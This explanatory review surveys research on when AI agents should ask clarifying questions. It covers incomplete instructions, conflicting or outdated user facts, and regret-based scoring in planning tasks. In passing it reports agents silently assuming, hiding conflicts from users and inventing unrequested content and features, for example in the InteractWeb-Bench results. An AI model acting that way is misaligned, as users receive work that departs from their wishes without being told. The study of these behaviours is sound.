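The same prompt had opposite effects on different models. Only Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two kinds of report apart without asking more needless questions. Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything, DeepSeek-V2 asked less than before, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A prompt that works for one model may therefore fail with another. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the individual figures are less useful now than the variation between models.

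Detection was fairly easy in this test because the summaries contained only about 18% of the words in the original reports. But the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code for longer before asking would have counted as failing to detect the gap.

To test the other stages, the researchers required agents to ask questions. Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions per problem and Qwen 3 Coder averaged 6.0, but they learned about the same amount. The researchers measured this by converting the agent's information into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checking how much the numbers changed after the user answered.

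Sonnet 4 needed fewer questions because it looked through the code first. When a summary mentioned a method that failed on a certain type of input, it asked which method, and the user named it. On another problem, Llama 3.1 asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the user had no information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the person reporting a problem probably wouldn't know.

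When the user answered its questions, Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of its rate with full reports. The figure was up to 80% for Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes didn't use the answers it got, and searched the code again for files the user had already told it to change. It solved 52% of problems when it had asked for the file locations and 55% when it hadn't.

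### A separate agent to look for gaps

An agent writing code may not stop to consider whether it understands the request. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, March 2026) therefore has one agent read and edit the code while a second watches its progress and looks for missing information.

Edwards and Schuster tested agents that could ask questions on incomplete versions of SWE-Bench Verified problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pair of agents solved 69.4% of them, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the revised paper from June, adds that Sonnet 4.5 solved 54.8% without asking and 70.4% with full instructions. The pair therefore recovered almost all of the performance lost to incomplete instructions.

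The pair also chose well when to ask. It asked nothing on 31.2% of the tasks and solved 76.9% of those. The agent that couldn't ask solved about as many of them (77.6%). We can calculate from these figures that the agent that couldn't ask solved only about 44% of the remaining tasks, whereas the pair solved 66%.

The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also solved 69.4% of the problems with this method, but it asked an average of 7.6 questions per task, compared with 2.1 for Sonnet 4.5.

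With the second agent, questions also came earlier. The single Sonnet 4.5 agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when it may already have written code based on a wrong assumption. The pair asked 42% of theirs early and 43% in the middle. But some questions have to wait until the agent has seen the code, as with Trinh and colleagues' databases.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation without a second agent, by prompting the model to judge its confidence in the next action separately from its uncertainty about the request. For example, an agent can be sure how to delete a file but unsure which file the user meant.

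Sonnet 4.5 lost only about 16 points when its instructions were incomplete, partly because it could read the rest of the project. The loss can be much greater when an agent has nothing else to consult. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 short programming problems and made three versions of each. One left out the goal, another left out technical requirements, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the baseline success rate was 89.0% with clarified problems and 8.9% with the incomplete versions. The rate was lowest for problems with vague terms, at 6.7%.

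ClarEval also found that agents with similarly good opening questions can differ in how quickly they get the information they need. Of the 11 agents tested, GPT-5-Coder identified 87% of the user's main intentions in its first reply, and Qwen2.5-Coder identified 86%. But GPT-5-Coder took an average of 1.5 turns to obtain each missing requirement it recovered, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4.

### Asking compared with trying again

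If an agent fails because it misunderstood the request, the user could explain the request more clearly or run the agent again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, April 2026) compared these approaches on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

In one condition, they rewrote the instructions to make the requirements explicit. In another, the agent could retry up to five times but received no explanation of what was wrong. In a third, it could retry after a simulated user explained how its work differed from what the user wanted. The researchers repeated each task three times:

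| Model | Measure | Original | Clearer instructions | Retry | Retry with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Average success | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5 | All three runs succeed | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average success | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All three runs succeed | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | Average success | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
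| Kimi 2.5 | All three runs succeed | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5, one attempt with clear instructions worked better than several attempts with the original ones. The two were about equal for Sonnet 4.6, and Kimi 2.5 did better with retries. The last two columns allow the same number of retries, so the difference between them shows the effect of the added information. The explanations raised average success by another 4 to 10 points.

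These figures probably overstate how much a conversation with a real user would help. The researchers based the clearer instructions on the program that grades the tasks, so the instructions included requirements a user might never think to mention. The agents also didn't have to notice that information was missing or ask for it, since the simulated user offered the explanation whenever an agent failed.

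Outside a benchmark, retrying also works only if the user notices the failure and the agent can undo it.

The study also shows why LHAW's success rates may be too optimistic for everyday use. LHAW counts a task as solved if any of three tries succeeds, but a user normally wants the first try to work. An OSWorld agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten tries, but only about 36% in all ten.

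### Results with newer models

Later tests suggest that more capable coding models still miss questions they need to ask. *CONTRA* (October 2026) tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older GPT-5-mini, with a limit of five questions. Both simple prompting and the method from *Ask or Assume?* often missed necessary questions. The paper's own method, also called CONTRA, looks for a wide range of possible questions, then keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves. It had the best combined score for precision and recall with all four models. It also scored higher than the coding tools Claude Code and OpenHands when they used the same model.

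Agents that build websites tend to fill gaps in their instructions with extra code. *InteractWeb-Bench* (April 2026) found that they usually treated incomplete requests as complete and began building. Some wrote more than 1,000 lines on average, and by the benchmark's measure, over 60% of their work contained invented content or features. Missing information hurt results much more than messy or confusing wording.

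Asking at the start also can't reveal requirements that the user hasn't thought of yet. In *SWE-INTERACT*, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a simulated user begins with a vague request, looks at the agent's work, and then adds details and new constraints. The best models solved about half the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, but only a quarter when the user revealed them gradually.

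## Requests that conflict with what the user said before

A user who reveals requirements gradually may also contradict an earlier one. Suppose a shopper tells a store's AI assistant on Monday to send all orders to their apartment. On Thursday they write, "I'm at my sister's until the 20th. Can you order a desk lamp so I can work here?" The assistant knows the sister's address because the shopper once sent a present there. The message implies that the lamp should go to the sister's home, though it doesn't mention delivery.

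If the assistant silently overwrites the saved address, the lamp probably reaches the right place. But the shopper never asked for a new default, so next month's order may go to Mill Lane too. If the assistant silently keeps the saved address, the lamp arrives at an empty apartment. In both cases the shopper sees only "Your lamp is on its way," so they can't tell which address the assistant used.

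The assistant can instead show both values and where they came from: "On Monday you asked me to send orders to 14 Oak Street. Today you said you're at your sister's until the 20th. Should I send the lamp to 9 Mill Lane, just this once?" The shopper can answer in one word, and "just this once" makes clear that later orders will still go to Oak Street. If correcting a misdirected delivery costs $10 and asking costs 50 cents, then under the cost rule described earlier, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

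### What the assistant has to store

To write that question, the assistant needs more than an address:

| | Saved address | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 14 Oak Street | 9 Mill Lane |
| Source | The shopper's instruction | A guess from the shopper's message and an old gift order |
| Time | Monday | Thursday, valid until the 20th |
| Confirmed by the shopper? | Yes | No |

The assistant needs the source to explain why it is asking, and the time to tell which value is newer or whether one has expired. The last row separates what the shopper approved from what the assistant inferred. If the assistant saves Mill Lane without marking it as inferred, it may later treat its own guess as the shopper's choice.

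Unlike the two "Q3 Plan" emails, the two addresses have different claims, because one has the shopper's approval and the other is more recent.

### Seeing a conflict and mentioning it

Models can often find a conflict when someone tells them to look for one. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 requests, mostly for writing such as emails and reviews. Each request included requirements for content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o wrote new requirements that contradicted existing ones, and the researchers added them to the end of the request. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. Annotators revised doubtful cases, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words followed by a demand to be "brief", because one email could satisfy both.

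This produced 864 requests with one conflict each. When the researchers asked the models whether a request contained a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average F1 score of 87.3% and GPT-4o 84.9%. The detailed scores imply that Sonnet 4.5 found about 99% of the conflicts but also reported a conflict in 26 of the 100 original requests, which had none.

When the models simply received the requests, with one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflicts 97.5% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned them in 45% of cases. It asked the user what to do in 36% of cases, and in the other 9% it chose a solution itself and said so.

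The models may not have noticed every conflict they failed to mention, because a model that finds conflicts when told to look may not look for them while writing an email. Whether or not the model noticed, the user gets a finished email with no warning, and people often miss broken requirements themselves, as a later section describes. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mentioned conflicts in 32% of cases with one or two conflicts and in 64% of cases with five or six. A model is therefore most likely to fail to mention a conflict when only one detail has changed, like the shopper's address.

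He and colleagues then added a prompt telling models to check for conflicts and ask about any they found:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict: no prompt | Asked about a real conflict: with prompt | Asked about a conflict that didn't exist: with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2% | 84% | 22% |

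With the prompt, the models rarely failed to ask about a conflict, but their false alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use, where most requests contain no conflict. If one request in ten had a conflict, GPT-4o would ask 96 useful questions and 360 needless ones in every 1,000 requests. Even Haiku 3.5, which raised the fewest false alarms, would ask more than twice as many needless questions as useful ones.

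When two requirements clashed, models were more likely to follow the later one. Researchers tested this by placing the new requirement before or after the one it contradicted. In a conversation, the newest message comes last, so a model with the same tendency would replace the earlier value without telling the user. However, the researchers put both requirements in a single message and used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer assistants in long conversations may behave differently.

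### Conflicts the request doesn't reveal

*ConInstruct* gives the model both sides of a conflict, but an assistant that knows its user may have to find one side among thousands of stored facts. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a seafood boil restaurant for an outing with a friend. The request looks harmless, but the assistant's records include the friend's shellfish allergy. In another case, a user wants to work in a quiet café, but the one they usually visit has live music that afternoon.

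The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to generate 185 fictional user profiles with about 2,000 facts each. For each request, the model wrote an average of four facts that determine whether there is a conflict, and added related facts that don't affect the answer. Of the 3,249 requests, 1,641 conflict with the stored facts and 1,608 don't.

The assistant has to decide whether to carry out the request and explain why. GPT-5.4 mini compares the reply with a reference answer and labels it PASS if the decision and the main reason are both right, WRONG if the decision is right but the reason is incomplete or irrelevant, and FAIL if the decision is wrong. Scoring the reason catches assistants that make the right decision by luck, such as one that rejects the seafood restaurant because of its price rather than the allergy.

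The table shows the share of replies that passed:

| Facts the model received | GPT-5.4 mini: conflict | GPT-5.4 mini: no conflict | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: conflict | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the deciding facts | 77% | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| All the facts | 56% | 91% | 72% | 74% |
| Facts found by keyword search | 40% | 91% | 57% | 78% |
| Facts found by PACEMAKER | 59% | 92% | 76% | 79% |

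Keyword search did poorly on conflicting requests because a request for a restaurant, for example, resembles facts about restaurants more than facts about a friend's health. With keyword search, GPT-5.4 mini made the wrong decision on 52% of these requests.

PACEMAKER, the researchers' own method, first identifies what could go wrong with a request, such as a conflict with a prior commitment, and searches for facts about that as well as about the request itself. It then follows links from those facts to similar ones and keeps the ten most relevant. With GPT-5.4 mini, it still made the wrong decision on 35% of requests that conflicted with what the user had said before. It retrieved all the deciding facts for only about 13% of all requests, although some of them were often enough to make the right decision.

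Some of the labels are questionable. Reviewers agreed with 98% of the "no conflict" labels in a sample, but only 88% of the "conflict" labels. In one example labeled a conflict, a user books a 6:30 a.m. ride to a beach workout and wants to stop at home before an 11:00 casting. The listed steps take just under three hours, which leaves plenty of time.

The expected response to a conflict is also a refusal, though a question would sometimes be better. One user had said they dislike loud nightlife, but asks for a table near the speakers at "a very loud nightclub restaurant". The reference answer treats this as a conflict. But the user explicitly asked for the noise, so they are more likely making an exception than forgetting their earlier preference. An assistant could mention that preference and ask, or just book the table.

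### Facts that have expired

A fact the user has stated can become outdated before the assistant uses it. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases into long chat histories in which the user never says that the old fact has changed. In some cases the same detail changes, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, a change in one detail undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work says months later that they have broken a leg. Cycling is then a bad suggestion, even though the user didn't mention their commute.

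The researchers test each case in three ways. They ask directly whether the old fact still holds, make a request that assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"), and make an ordinary request that depends on the current situation, such as one for a commute plan. A reply is correct if it takes the change into account:

| Model | What changed | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Ordinary request |
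|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | The same detail | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A related detail | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | The same detail | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | A related detail | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. As in *ConInstruct*, it did much better when asked about the problem than when it had to raise it itself. This is worrying for assistants that act, because requests often contain assumptions. A user who has moved may, out of habit, still ask an assistant to "send it to my place in Seattle."

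*STALE* gives credit for recognizing the new situation, but an agent shouldn't always act on such an inference. In one case, a user who has said they live in Portland mentions finding a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that they no longer live there, but they could be on vacation. An assistant that changed their delivery address on this evidence would be replacing what the user said with a guess.

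### When no rule can choose

An assistant can't settle every conflict with a fixed rule, such as using the newest value. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 541 cases, of three types, in which such rules fail because the stored facts don't determine an answer.

In 193 cases, the right answer depends on a circumstance that the request leaves out. For example, Greg, who works through fire seasons, usually drinks only on Fridays and Saturdays. But he drank on a Wednesday when he had Thursday off, and declined on a Friday before an early equipment check. His choice depends on whether he has duties the next day, so an assistant advising him about drinking should ask about that.

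In 121 cases, the user keeps switching between two habits. For example, Ethan logged every expense for three weeks, then gave up and checked only his bank balance for about six weeks. He logged expenses again for two weeks, returned to balance checks, and then tried logging once more for ten days. Under the newest-value rule, the assistant would suggest setting up detailed budgets again, although each attempt at logging has been shorter than the last. The assistant would do better to ask him what makes logging a burden.

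In the other 227 cases, sources disagree. In one, Elena wants medication instructions for her daughter's daycare. A clinic record says the child must not have ibuprofen, but Elena says the pediatrician recommended it and suspects that the clinic mixed up two patients with similar names. She also disputes a daycare log that reports vomiting after ibuprofen. The assistant could follow another child's file if it always trusted official records, or put the child at risk if it always trusted the user. Asking Elena again wouldn't help, because she has already given her account. The assistant should advise her to check with the pediatrician before anyone changes the instructions.

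Counting the evidence on each side doesn't work well either. In the cases that depend on circumstances, a majority vote among the stored facts ended in a tie 28% of the time.

Two language models graded the replies from 0 to 4 on each of five skills, including noticing the conflict, expressing suitable confidence and asking for missing information. Even when given all the relevant facts, the best of the five models scored less than 15 out of 20. Asking for missing information was the weakest skill for every model, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When users switched between habits, the models averaged about 3.5 for sticking to the stored facts but only about 0.7 for asking. They described the user's history accurately, then recommended something without asking why it had failed before.

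Yang and colleagues also had the models choose a type of response before writing it. The options included committing to an answer, asking, verifying the facts and suggesting a reversible trial. Sonnet 5 chose to verify in 74% of the disputes between sources, and its replies improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro still committed to an answer in 40% of these disputes, so offering a model better options doesn't ensure it will use them.

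### Keeping both sides of a conflict

An assistant can't show the user two conflicting values if its memory kept only one. Yang and colleagues turned their cases into long series of conversations and had four memory systems extract the facts. Letta preserved the complete conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. If a system keeps the clinic's record but loses Elena's objection, the assistant has no sign that the advice about ibuprofen is in dispute.

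A system that stores both the old and new facts also has to compare them. Chao and colleagues examined a memory system called LightMem. When new evidence arrived, the three memories it recalled included the outdated fact in 60.5% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those outdated facts as needing an update. When a later request assumed the old fact, the replies were wrong 99% of the time, even when LightMem had retrieved the new evidence.

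Their own system, CUPMEM, makes the comparison as soon as new information arrives. It decides whether to keep each related memory, mark it as out of date, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown. It also checks details that the change might affect indirectly, such as the commute of someone who has moved. Later replies can rely only on memories that are still active.

This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was largest on requests that assumed an old fact, where the score rose from zero to 76.5%. On ordinary requests, the score reached only 37.5%, well below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro without such a system.

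The "unknown" mark may be the most useful one for an agent. CUPMEM uses it to stop the assistant from relying on the old value, and a designer could also use it to trigger a question. But the marks show only whether a value is current. The system would also need to record that the shopper had confirmed the chosen address, so that it doesn't replace that address with a guess.

### Seeing conflicts that aren't there

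An assistant that watches for conflicts can start to see them between compatible facts. In *SubtleMemory*, a benchmark by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), one user likes minimalist design at home and bold colors in the science workshops she runs for children. Both are true, and an assistant helping with her apartment needs only the first. By contrast, she can't both prefer reusable shopping bags and never use them. On contradictions like this, a reply is correct only if it leaves the conflict unresolved.

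The researchers compared a general prompt with a more detailed one on 141 questions, giving the models the relevant conversations directly. The detailed prompt defines a conflict as mutually exclusive claims about the same thing. It says that background facts and extra requirements the assistant can also meet are not conflicts, and that a newer statement doesn't override an older one unless the user presents it as an update. If a real conflict affects the answer, the model must ask for clarification. The table shows the share of correct replies:

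| Model | Contradictions: general prompt | Contradictions: detailed prompt | Compatible facts to combine: general prompt | Compatible facts to combine: detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 33% | 86% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 42% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 81% | 82% | 82% |

All three models handled contradictions better with the detailed prompt. But GPT-4o mini got worse at combining compatible facts, probably in part because it started treating some of them as conflicts. The drop was only six of 22 questions, so its size is uncertain. GPT-5.4 improved on contradictions without getting worse at combining facts, which suggests that stronger models can distinguish conflicting facts from compatible ones.

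Even people who design tests can find it hard to tell a contradiction from two compatible statements. One *SubtleMemory* case treats "young adult" and "realistic fiction" as contradictory descriptions of the novel *The Fault in Our Stars*. The first describes the intended readers and the second describes the content, so both can be true. An assistant that asked which was correct would only puzzle the user.

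The prompt's definition also applies to the shopper's addresses. The assistant can keep both Oak Street and Mill Lane in memory, because a person can receive parcels at two places. The addresses conflict only when the assistant has to choose where to send the lamp, so it should ask then, not when the shopper first mentions the visit.

### Correct replies and prevented mistakes

None of these five studies measures how many wrong actions the assistant avoids by asking. They all score what the assistant writes, and no user answers its questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that *PACE* tests whether an assistant judges a request correctly, not whether it can carry out the task. Wang and colleagues limit *SubtleMemory* to single replies.

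AgentAbstain comes closer because it checks what agents do when requirements conflict, but it too stops before the user can answer. A direct test would give agents an ordering tool and a confirmed address, send them messages like the one about the lamp, and count how many parcels go to the wrong place when the agent asks first and when it doesn't. It would also need many orders with no conflict, to count needless questions.

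## Planning agents that question human operators

Ask2Decide (Tang, Fan and colleagues, *From Questions to Decisions*, November 2026) is a benchmark that scores the plans agents produce after a chance to ask questions. Its 43 tasks include routing vans, rostering nurses and choosing ingredients for a candy blend. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, and can use a *solver*, a program that finds the best plan once someone has written the problem as mathematics.

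An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are in neither the request nor the records. For example, the operator may know that a truck broke down this morning, or that a care worker's certificate has lapsed although the records still list it. The tasks contain 235 such facts. About half change a number in the records, and most of the others add a rule or take something out of use.

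The agent can question the operator before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. The researchers warn the agent that its first plan will count, so it has a reason to ask early. The operator can send at most 15 messages.

The simulated operator answers only questions about specific objects, such as a vehicle or a customer, and turns down questions that cover more than three. It reveals nothing in response to "Any other constraints?" Without these limits, an agent could collect every fact with one vague question, as Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned to do. The limits also make the test harder than many real conversations, because a cooperative dispatcher would often give a useful answer to "Is there anything else I should know?"

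### Two return times

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but the operator knows that it must be back by 10:00 today and that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

Only the first fact changes the best plan, although the two sound equally important. The best plan already brings vehicle 2 back before 10:40, so an agent that asks about vehicle 2 uses up a question and ends up with the same routes. An agent that asks "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" avoids sending that vehicle on a trip it can't finish in time.

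Tang and colleagues call vehicle 2's deadline a *twin*, a fact that has the same form as an important one but doesn't change the best plan. The benchmark contains 95 twins. An agent that asks about everything will uncover important facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what its plan depends on should uncover more of the important facts.

### The regret of a missing fact

To measure how much a fact matters, the researchers first need a score for plans. The *loss* of a plan *x* in a problem θ is

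$$
\ell(x;\theta)=
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the plan is infeasible}\\[4pt]
\min\left\{1,\ \dfrac{f(x;\theta)-z(\theta)}{|z(\theta)|}\right\} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

where *f* is the cost of the plan and *z* is the lowest cost any plan could achieve. An *infeasible* plan is one that nobody can carry out, such as a route that brings a vehicle back after its deadline. A route 20% longer than the shortest possible one has a loss of 0.2.

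An agent that doesn't know whether a fact holds faces two possible problems, θ₀ without the fact and θ₁ with it, and has to choose one plan for both. The *regret* of the missing fact is the loss that even the safest plan risks:

$$
\Delta=\min_{x}\ \max\{\ell(x;\theta_0),\ \ell(x;\theta_1)\}
$$

The formula scores each plan by the larger of its two losses, then picks the plan with the lowest score. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule, called *minimax regret*, in 1951.

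Suppose only two plans are possible for the rides:

| Plan | Distance | Vehicle 1 returns | Vehicle 2 returns | Loss if vehicle 1 can return at 11:40 | Loss if it must return by 10:00 | Worse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 km | 11:20 | 10:15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60 km | 9:50 | 10:30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Plan A is shorter but fails completely if vehicle 1 has the early deadline. Plan B works either way but may add 10 km of unnecessary driving. B is therefore the safest plan, and the regret of not knowing vehicle 1's deadline is 0.2. Plan A brings vehicle 2 back at 10:15, so it is the best plan whether or not vehicle 2 has to return by 10:40. The regret of not knowing vehicle 2's deadline is therefore zero.

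In the real task, the regret for vehicle 1's deadline is 0.353, because the shortest plan that meets it is about 35% longer than the shortest plan based on the records alone. If the agent knows all the other hidden facts, that regret drops to 0.007. By contrast, a rule limiting rides to 25 minutes has no regret on its own but a regret of 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once and work down the list, because each answer can change the value of the next question.

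A fact can also reduce profit without being worth asking about. In the candy task, two ingredient prices differ from those in the records, and both differences reduce profit. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so this fact's regret is zero when the agent knows the other facts. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

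### Measuring a question without a human judge

A solver can calculate regret by comparing plans made with and without the fact, so nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, also hide facts from planning agents, but they assign each fact one of three levels of importance, and a language model assesses whether the agent's questions covered it. The levels reflect whether a fact can change the mathematical formulation of the problem, and such a fact may still leave the best plan unchanged.

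In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) score each question in a version of Battleship by how much it narrows down the positions of hidden ships. Like Deng and colleagues' reward, this measure could rate a question about vehicle 2 as highly as one about vehicle 1, whereas regret counts only information that can improve the plan.

People still have to write the hidden facts and the mathematical version of each task. For the two hardest tasks, the solver can't prove which plan is best, so it gives a range for the regret instead of an exact value. Regret also doesn't account for probability, so a deadline that applies once a year counts as much as one that applies every other day. Horvitz's expected-cost rule would give the rare deadline less weight.

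An agent can't calculate a fact's regret during the task if it doesn't know what the fact might be. But it could use its solver to check how the plan would change if, for example, vehicle 1 had to return earlier, and ask about the changes that matter most. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions this way but haven't tested it.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* uses the word "regret" for something else, namely how far a whole conversation falls short of a reference strategy.

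### What four models asked

The researchers ran each of four models once on all 43 tasks, with a simulated operator. The last two columns show the share of hidden facts the agent had learned before it submitted its first plan:

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss when given all facts | Important facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
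| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the researchers gave the models every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information. Agents rarely produced plans that were feasible but slightly too expensive. For example, infeasible plans account for 0.58 of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss of 0.60.

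These failure rates don't show how often such an agent would fail in a real office. When building the tasks, the researchers checked that an agent couldn't find the best plan without the hidden facts, but in an office the records would be good enough on many days.

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This is only a weak preference for important facts, and 43 tasks are too few to measure it precisely. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% interval is 42% to 63% for important facts and 30% to 53% for twins. These figures include facts that operators volunteered. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 39% of the important facts and 27% of the twins by asking about them.

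Asking good questions was harder on larger tasks. On 17 of these, with many flights, ships or clients, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, compared with 3.3 on the easiest tasks. It learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of their twins, so its questions no longer favored the facts that mattered. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 on these tasks even when it knew all the facts, which means better questions alone wouldn't have been enough.

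Ge and colleagues found that agents also stop asking too soon. None of the four models they tested uncovered all the main missing facts in more than 60% of runs. When they had one model keep a list of unresolved gaps while it asked open questions, it still declared itself ready too early in 41% of runs.

### Recovering after a rejection

Rejections helped every model in Ask2Decide. After up to two revisions, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.45 for three of the models. GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it asked fewer than one question per task. The final results alone don't show how much the first plans of the other three models differed.

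Recovery also depends on an operator who can tell that a plan is wrong. In Ask2Decide, the operator has access to a check of each plan against the true conditions. A dispatcher without that check would have to notice in a long timetable that vehicle 1 returns twenty minutes late, and if they missed it, the error might go unnoticed until passengers discovered it.

### How people answered the agent

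Tang and colleagues recruited 19 participants to see how people behave as operators. The participants completed 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks and wrote 321 replies, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. They saw the hidden facts as notes, answered the agent in their own words, and accepted or rejected its plans. The researchers compared the participants with a default simulated user, a language model given the notes and the rules for answering in a single prompt.

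People and the default simulated user differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. People left out the fact that would have corrected the plan in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulated user. A person might write only that the plan won't work, or give a hint, so the agent has to find out why. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation, compared with 35 for the simulated user.

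Overall, these habits didn't make people worse operators than the default simulated user. The agent's first plan was infeasible in 33% of sessions with people and 48% of simulated runs, perhaps partly because people disclosed slightly more facts per reply. The final plan was infeasible in 7.6% of sessions with people (about six) and 6.1% of simulated runs (about four). These are too few cases to show that leaving out the correcting fact made the final plans worse.

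The 43% figure is a rough estimate because the study had only 19 participants and one planning agent. The participants also weren't experts in routing or staffing. They had the notes in front of them, and an optional helper could point out which note a question was about. A real operator working from memory might forget a fact or fail to see that it is relevant. Tang and colleagues describe the study as ongoing work that they will update.

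### Building a simulator from the replies

The researchers used the sessions to build CalOp, the simulated operator that answered the four models. It produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program decides how to behave, for example whether to reject a plan with or without an explanation, and how long the reply should be. It draws these choices at random, at the rates observed in nine of the participants.
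2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's question covers. If the agent names an object whose details have changed, the reply must include the change.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply at the chosen length, imitating real replies from other tasks.

This separates how a person answers from what is true. CalOp can answer as briefly or unhelpfully as the participants did after a wrong plan, but it isn't supposed to invent a deadline.

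To check whether CalOp replied like a person, the researchers first gave it the conversation that had preceded each of the 321 human replies. They compared its replies with the human ones on 11 measures, including length and the number of facts disclosed. CalOp's average gap from the participants was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the default simulated user. When replying to a wrong plan, CalOp left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, close to the human rate.

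In an accuracy check, only 1.1% of CalOp's answers about individual notes were wrong or invented. A scripted agent that asked about every note found the best plan on 21 of the 22 tasks. On the remaining task, CalOp mentioned a football match but not that the person couldn't attend it.

Finally, they compared the plans an agent reached with each kind of operator:

| Operator | Final plan is the best possible | Final plan is feasible | Loss of final plan |
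|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 92% | 0.117 |
| Default simulated user | 83% | 94% | 0.085 |
| CalOp | 77% | 92% | 0.100 |

CalOp was closer to people on feasibility and loss, and the default simulated user was closer on how often the agent found the best plan. All these differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence that CalOp writes like the participants is stronger than the evidence that it leads to the same plans. The similarity in writing may also be somewhat overstated, because the 321 replies include those used to set CalOp's behavior, and the researchers chose the version with the smallest gap of the five they compared.

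### Simulated users compared with people

Larger studies have found similar differences in customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing the customer in τ-bench, the test that Deng and colleagues adapted. Both groups did the same 165 tasks with the same agent, which succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

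Models prompted to act as users also give details earlier than real users do in ordinary chatbot conversations, so an agent tested with them has less need to ask questions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) found that these models conveyed 70% to 77% of their request in the first message, while real users conveyed 56%.

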